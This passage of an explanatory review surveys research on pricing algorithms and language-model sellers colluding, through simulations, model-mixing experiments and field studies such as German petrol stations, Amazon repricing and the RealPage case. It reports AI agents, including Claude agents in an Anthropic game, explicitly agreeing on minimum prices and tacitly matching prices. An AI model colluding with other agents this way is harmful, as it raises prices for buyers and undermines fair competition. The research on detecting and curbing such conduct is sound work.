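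A seller that knows it faces a copy can also infer that the copy will make the same decision. Suppose it believes that if it changes its price, its rival will make the same change with probability b. Its expected profit then follows the same formula that a Kantian seller maximizes, with b in place of the moral weight κ. In a single round of the standard two-seller market, a selfish seller with b = 0.5 charges 1.71, the same as a seller that cares half as much about its rival as about itself. At b = 1, it charges the monopoly price.

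The reasoning is controversial, because one seller's choice doesn't cause the other's. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models accept it by giving nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a score for how similar the other player was. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. In their written reasoning, they cited their own payoff and rarely the welfare of both players.

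Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity score, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent similarity and never at 100 percent, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players. If each of three rivals independently has an 80 percent chance of following a price rise, all three will follow only 51 percent of the time.

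### Claude agents in a pricing game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One told the others in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents watched a public board of listings and matched each other's prices to the penny.

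Anthropic also counts coordinating prices without communicating as collusion. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because competing sellers of interchangeable goods would also end up charging the same price, though one closer to cost. The game didn't compare copies of one model with a mixture of models, so it can't show how much using the same model contributed.

Copies tend to do the same thing, but it isn't always what earns the highest reward. In another of the company's experiments, a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all adopted the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Agents that reasoned as near-copies should have cooperated. In a software project, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their work the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

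### Changing one difference at a time

In the standard two-seller market, Keppo and colleagues paired sellers that differed in one respect. The language models were versions of DeepSeek-R1. They ran each pairing ten times. A run ended when the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Excess over competitive price | Rounds until prices settled |
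|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Language model and Q-learning program that no longer learns | 1.51 | 2% | Never |
| Language model and Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% | Never |
| Large model and smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |

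Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ. Their results for patience support a narrower conclusion, that impatience lowered prices and the difference between sellers added little. When a patient seller faced a short-sighted one, the price was about halfway between the price with two patient sellers and the price with two short-sighted sellers, which was the lowest of the three.

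When the same researchers used GPT-5 Mini, differences between the sellers even helped them, lowering prices but bringing profits closer to those of a perfect cartel. Two patient sellers charged an average of 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. If both had charged that throughout, they would have lost so many buyers that their collusion index would have been only 0.14. The average was 2.00 when one seller was patient and the other short-sighted, and 2.09 when they had unequal data. On the same assumption, those prices would give indexes of 0.96 and 0.83. Each average comes from five runs.

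Unequal data should matter in theory because a seller has little to fear from a rival that can't see its price cuts. Let C be the collusive profit, D the profit from undercutting, N the competitive profit and ρ the chance that the rival notices a cut. Collusion then requires a discount factor of at least

δ = (D − C) / [(D − C) + ρ(C − N)]

For the monopoly price in the two-seller market, this is 0.39 if the rival always notices, 0.56 if it notices half the time, and 0.87 if it notices one time in ten. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the seller without data held its price at 1.60, while the other tested lower prices and settled at 1.55, which would earn it about 12 percent more than its rival.

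The experiment had no pair in which both sellers lacked data, so it can't separate the effect of unequal data from the effect of less data. Missing information can lower prices without any difference between the sellers. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues found that hiding rivals' prices roughly halved the excess over the competitive price even when both sellers ran the same model.

Keppo and colleagues think the Q-learning programs disrupted collusion because they couldn't interpret a language model's attempts to signal cooperation. But these programs had first learned to price against copies of themselves, and Q-learning programs also lose their high prices when they meet unfamiliar programs of their own kind. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, a change of partner cut the index from 0.85 to about 0.20. The unfamiliar partner may therefore matter more than the difference in algorithm.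 The 2 and 8 percent figures also understate the sellers' prices, because they use the lower of the two last-round prices for runs that never settled.

Keppo and colleagues see a parallel in German petrol stations, where margins rose only after all local competitors had adopted pricing software. But stations can all use pricing software without using the same program.

Differences in model size barely changed the price, but they more than doubled the time prices took to settle. In one run, the larger model kept its price fairly steady around 1.82 while the smaller one tried different prices and gradually followed. Once the smaller model had settled at 1.80 to 1.85, the larger one cut its price to 1.75 and took more of the sales.

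### Adding more copies

Keppo and colleagues also tested markets with three, four and five patient DeepSeek-R1 sellers and reported price increases of 36, 11 and 3 percent, respectively. They measured all three increases against the two-seller competitive price of 1.47. But the competitive price falls as sellers are added, so the table compares each market with its own competitive price.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Excess over competitive price |
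|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

Three sellers took 208 rounds to settle and four took 542, while five had not settled after 1,000. The 1.51 for five sellers is again the lowest price in the last round, so their average was higher. More sellers made collusion slower and weaker, as Stigler's theory predicts, but prices stayed above the competitive level.

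Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price of 2.00. They may have found it by maximizing profit or settled on it because it is a round number.

### Markets with several models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* mixed models from four companies in markets with four sellers. Of the eleven markets, four had a single model running all the sellers, six had two models running two sellers each, and one had all four models. Each market ran 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. In the same-model markets, the collusion index ranged from 0.79 with Claude to −0.15 with GPT, whose prices went above the monopoly level. The table compares each mixed market with the average of the same-model markets for the models in it.

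| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average of same-model markets | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 of 20 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 of 20 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 of 20 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 of 20 |

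Mixing models didn't by itself reduce collusion. Mixed markets averaged 0.31 on the collusion index and same-model markets 0.40, but the gap could easily be due to chance. Pairs that included Gemini scored higher than their same-model markets, and pairs without it scored lower, but none of the differences for individual pairs is reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. There is stronger evidence that mixing all four models lowered the index. Half of those runs ended near the competitive price, and buyers were almost as well off as under competition.

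GPT was the main obstacle to stable prices. Prices settled in only 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers, compared with 102 of 120 runs without them. The GPT sellers kept moving their prices towards their rivals', and the rivals responded each time.

### Who profits from the high price

Where two models shared a market, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. So Gemini, which did the most to raise prices, earned the least of the three models that colluded. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. This six-cent difference helped DeepSeek reach an index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. In the market with all four models, the order was slightly different, with Claude just ahead of DeepSeek.

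*Who Leads and Who Collects* compares this with older theories of price leadership, in which the leader keeps the price high and its followers sell more by charging slightly less. In the market with a large and a small DeepSeek-R1, however, the model that had led ended up charging the lower price. A leader is at a disadvantage only if it lets its followers keep charging less than it does.

Leading can be the selfish choice, even though it might look generous. Suppose two companies each control two of the four sellers, and each company chooses one model for its pair. If the rival uses DeepSeek, choosing Gemini yields an index of 0.59, while choosing DeepSeek yields 0.24. If the rival uses Gemini, the best choice is Claude, at 0.95. If the rival uses Claude, the best choice is Gemini, at 0.88. On these averages, two selfish companies would choose different models, one Claude and the other Gemini,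 and end up in the most collusive of the eleven markets.

### Is collusion a property of the model?

*Who Leads and Who Collects* concludes that the choice of model matters, because the same market and instructions produced such different results. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) offers some support. Its three proprietary models charged more than the competitive price in markets with two and three sellers, but colluded less strongly with three.

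The property could be a regard for rivals, a high opening price or a habit of following. The next table compares opening and final prices in same-model markets. Its other columns show how sellers behaved across all markets where their model appeared.

| Model | Opening price | Final price | Cuts its price after a new undercut, rounds 2–30 | The same, after round 30 | Rounds with a price change, after round 30 |
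|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.00 | 2.29 | 51% | 22% | 8% |
| Claude | 2.50 | 1.91 | 54% | 18% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 1.51 | 63% | 31% | 27% |
| GPT | 1.87 | 2.62 | 23% | 30% | 23% |

Opening prices alone don't explain the differences. DeepSeek opened higher than Claude on average but finished 0.40 lower, and GPT opened lowest and finished highest. Gemini and Claude stand out because, after following rivals down at first, they mostly held their prices, even when a rival undercut them.

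Inertia explains both the profitable prices and the four runs where the Gemini sellers got stuck at 3.00, which lowered their total profit. Regard for rivals might explain why a seller keeps its price high while a rival undercuts it, but it doesn't explain those four runs. A seller that cared about its rivals as much as itself would have cut its price, since that would have raised the group's total profit. Inertia also left most undercuts unpunished, so these markets are better evidence of collusion as an outcome than as conduct.

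The models' notes would lead one to expect otherwise. Gemini's and Claude's notes mentioned cooperating or coordinating in about half of all rounds. DeepSeek's mentioned price wars in 53 percent of rounds, far more than the others, yet markets where every seller ran DeepSeek had the lowest prices. In the GPT-4 experiment of Fish and colleagues, by contrast, worry about price wars was associated with higher prices.

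A habit like this is specific to a model version and its instructions. Four patient DeepSeek-R1 sellers averaged 1.63 in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, while four sellers running the cheaper DeepSeek Flash averaged 1.51 in a market with the same demand. *Who Leads and Who Collects* used only one prompt, and changing the prompt has changed prices substantially in other studies.

### Which differences break collusion?

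Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, also found that sellers don't need models from the same supplier to collude. They used the market of Lin and colleagues, in which two sellers can each make two goods. They scored how far the sellers divided the goods between them, from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe). The table shows the average of 15 runs for each pair.

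| Same model | Score | Different models | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |

The mixed pairs scored slightly higher on average, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. A written ban on collusion barely changed the average across all six pairs, which was 3.02 with the ban and 3.10 without it. Automatic monitoring with fines lowered the average to 1.82 and worked on both mixed and matched pairs.

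Running the same model may have mattered little here because the market already has a focal point. Each seller can make one of the goods more cheaply, so the obvious division is for each to keep that good. In a market with one kind of product and many possible prices, sellers have no equally obvious price to settle on, so shared habits can do more to help them coordinate.

The studies suggest that using models of different brands or sizes doesn't stop sellers from colluding. Prices fell when a seller cared only about immediate profit or couldn't see its rival's prices, and they failed to settle when one seller kept changing its price. Two copies of the same model with any of these weaknesses would collude no better. With simple learning algorithms, however, collusion can result entirely from sellers running the same algorithm, as it does with two identical bandit algorithms that make no random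 choices.

Neither Keppo and colleagues nor *Who Leads and Who Collects* told sellers whether they faced a copy of themselves, so their results don't show what sellers would do if they knew. Sellers who believed they faced a copy might set higher prices, even if the belief were false. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores even when the scores were random noise, and that models asked to judge another model's reasoning consistently rated it as very similar to their own.

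## Have pricing programs raised prices in real markets?

Field studies of pricing programs are better evidence about prices than about motives, because researchers can see the prices that customers pay but rarely the program that set them. Simulations let researchers inspect the programs, but only in an invented market.

### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public transparency unit. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records to study pricing software, which became widely available to German stations in 2017. The records don't show which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred this from sudden changes in how a station set its prices.

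The 2021 version of Assad and colleagues' paper covers 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018. For each station, the researchers found the week when each of three measures changed most sharply: how often the station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. If two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other, they assumed the station had adopted pricing software. They identified 3,323 such stations, and more than half of the changes came in the spring or summer of 2017. The published version uses four signs of adoption, including how strongly prices respond to the cost of crude oil and to the weather. It classes about 20 percent of stations as adopters, according to a summary by Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the paper.

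Adopters tended to face more competition to begin with, so comparing them with other stations would be misleading. The study instead used differences in adoption between brands. A station is more likely to adopt the software if many other stations of its brand have, and a brand's national policy shouldn't depend on conditions around one station. The table shows the estimates from the 2021 version. A market here is a postcode, and the ranges are based on the reported standard errors.

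| Market | Change in margin (cents per litre) | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Station with no local competitor adopts | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| Station with local competitors adopts | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Two stations, one adopts | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Two stations, both adopt | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

Where neither of two stations adopted a pricing program, the average margin was 8.4 cents, so an increase of 3.2 cents is about 38 percent. Prices rose by about 4 cents per litre, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. In the published version, margins in markets with two or three stations likewise rose only where all of them adopted, by almost 40 percent.

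Local monopolies gained little, which suggests that the software weakened competition, since better demand prediction or cost tracking alone should have helped them too. This comparison is weak by itself because the range for monopolies includes the 0.9 cents that other stations gained. The comparison between one adopter and two is stronger evidence, though both stations adopted in only about 100 markets.

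The study followed the same markets over time, so station owners' lasting dispositions can't explain why margins rose after they installed software. Vendors say their programs are designed to maximize profit, and one estimates that 80 to 90 percent of owners keep the default settings. But another vendor advertised that its software avoids price wars, so some of the restraint that Q-learning programs had to learn may have been built in.

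### Why did margins take a year to rise?

After both stations in a market had adopted pricing programs, margins were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months, 1.2 cents higher in the next six, and 3.9 cents higher after that. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that the programs were learning to collude. If the programs were just tracking costs better, margins should have risen almost immediately, and if they had failed to learn to compete, margins should have started high and fallen as the programs improved.

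The stations also became 18 percentage points more likely to follow each other's price cuts within five minutes. They did not become comparably more likely to follow price rises. The station that usually charged more became less likely to undercut its rival, although this result is only marginally significant. If a rival repeatedly matches a program's price cuts within minutes, the program could learn that those cuts win few extra customers.

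But matching a price cut may be ordinary competition, and the delay has other possible explanations. Coupled programs may also start with low prices and later move to high ones together. Managers may have needed a year to trust the software or adjust its settings. People can be slow to raise prices even when they collude openly. Assad and colleagues cite research on the vitamin cartels of the 1990s, which took several years to raise prices.

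The delay is uncertain. Only the increase after the first year is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, with an estimated range of 0.4 to 7.4 cents. Few markets were in the data for long after both stations had adopted pricing programs.

Assad and colleagues point out that simulated Q-learning programs also learn slowly. However, stations whose repricing sped up went from about six price changes a day to nine, and at that rate the 400,000 rounds that the fastest of Calvano and colleagues' programs needed would take more than 120 years. If the stations' programs learned to collude, they must have learned much more efficiently, perhaps by starting with historical data, as vendors say their programs do.

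Examining the software would help, but vendors reveal little about it or its users. A trade magazine reported that the Danish vendor a2i Systems was selling its product in Germany, but the company told the researchers that it had never been active there. Clark and Ershov add that nobody knows whether neighbouring stations used the same program. If they did, the supplier may have coordinated their prices without the programs having to learn about each other.

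### Repricing on Amazon

Many independent sellers on Amazon use repricing tools, which change prices automatically when a competitor does. Most of these tools offer only a few simple rules, so the high prices they produce are easier to explain than those of a learning program. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that sellers who started using such tools cut their prices by 17 percent on average, and market prices fell by 10 percent.

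If every seller's tool undercuts the others, prices fall until nobody makes money. Repricing companies therefore developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, both competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent after a seller adopted a resetting strategy. A product that went through the average fall and then this rise would end up less than 1 percent above its starting price, but this comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different sets of products.

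Resetting can be profitable even for a selfish seller. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make. They take turns changing their prices, and each round the cheaper seller sells 20 units minus its price. The monopoly price is 10, which would earn 100 per round. The first seller always undercuts the second by 1. The second also undercuts by 1, but resets its price to 16 whenever undercutting would bring it down to 4. The lower price then averages 9.6 across rounds, and the sellers together earn 89 percent of the monopoly profit. The seller that resets earns about 38 per round and its rival about 50. Resetting helps the rival more, but a selfish seller would still do it, because it would earn nothing if prices kept falling.

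In some of Klein's simulations, the program that repeatedly jumped back to a high price could have earned more with another strategy. Amazon sellers have fewer strategies to choose from, and Musolff finds that a model in which sellers choose the best pricing rule available to them fits the data better than the standard theory of price cycles. In that model, the average price over a cycle is the monopoly price. Jumps back to a high price were still relatively rare in the data, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool.

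Resetting produces high prices without any punishment. The undercutting program follows its rival's price up because its rule is to stay just below that price, and the same rule would take it down too. But people chose resetting to avoid competing, so it is better evidence of what sellers want than of what programs learn by themselves.

Other evidence from Amazon is more favourable to buyers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, examined nearly 2,400 product searches. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, they found that prices fall in categories where algorithmic pricing is widespread and shoppers consider few options. Sellers on Amazon also bid against each other for advertising. If their programs learned to bid less, the lower advertising costs could reduce prices even if the programs were colluding.

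### Faster and slower sellers

Prices can also rise because one seller responds faster than another. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday mornings. The daily retailer charged 10 percent more than the fastest one for the same products, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 percent more.

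Speed can have this effect in the standard two-seller market. Suppose a slow seller sets its price first, and a fast seller then chooses the price that earns it the most in that round. If the slow seller charges the competitive price of 1.47, the fast seller will too. But if the slow seller charges 1.64, the fast seller's best reply is 1.55. The slow seller then earns 0.237 and the fast seller 0.295, compared with 0.223 each under competition, and the collusion index is 0.38.

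Neither seller punishes or rewards the other. The slow seller keeps its price up because it knows the fast one will respond to any cut, and the fast seller responds only because that is immediately profitable. Brown and MacKay call this commitment. The slow seller is committed to a price it can't quickly change, and the fast one to a program that reacts. Prices are above the competitive level, but this isn't collusion under Harrington's definition.

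An observer could easily mistake the slow seller's behaviour for kindness. It charges 1.64 when its rival charges 1.55. If both sellers set their prices at the same time, a seller would do this only if it valued its rival's profit about half as much as its own (a λ of about 0.5). The same problem arose with an older theory, a special case of Brown and MacKay's model, in which sellers expect their rivals to follow them.

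Brown and MacKay fitted a model to the retailers' prices and market shares, and estimate that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5 percent and profits by 10 percent. These figures come from comparing the real market with a simulated one in which all five retailers set prices simultaneously, so they depend on the model being right. The slower retailers may also have charged more for other reasons, such as having more loyal customers.

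Commitment might also explain the German results. Assad and colleagues doubt this because the theory predicts that prices will rise when only one of two stations gets faster software, and they found no such rise. But Brown and MacKay show that prices can also rise when all sellers commit to programs that respond to one another, so they consider both collusion and mutual commitment possible explanations for the higher margins where both stations adopted the software.

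### RealPage

The best-known legal case over pricing software concerns shared data and a common supplier, not programs that learned to collude by themselves. RealPage sells software that landlords use to set rents. In a filing about one of those landlords, Willow Bridge, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential lease data, which it used to train and run its software. The department said the landlords understood that this was likely to align their pricing.

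RealPage agreed to settle the federal case in November 2025, and a judge approved the settlement in May 2026. The company must stop using competitors' confidential data to set rents and stop training its models on active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). The Justice Department filed a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge in July. A group of states says the federal deal doesn't end their own claims against RealPage, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. A federal court has also approved a settlement of a lawsuit by renters, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026).

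These settlements don't establish how much the software raised rents. If the Justice Department's account is right, the landlords didn't need to care about one another, since each could expect to profit from sharing its data as long as its competitors did the same. Dorner argued in 2021 that arrangements built around a common pricing program might already justify new laws, but that it was probably too early to legislate against self-learning programs.

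### Language models in use

None of these field studies measured the disposition of a language model that a firm used to set prices, and no other published study appears to have done so. The German data end in 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT. Experiments that mix models from different companies show that the choice of model can affect prices, but not which models firms use or what instructions firms give them.

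A field study would need both pieces of information, and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) note that firms' pricing technology is rarely public. If researchers could get this information, they could study what happens when a developer withdraws an old model. Every firm that uses the model has to switch at about the same time, for reasons unrelated to its own market. Researchers could test the old and new models in one-shot games and then see whether prices rose more where the new model was more cooperative. They would also have to compare the models' skill at pricing, which is likely to differ too.
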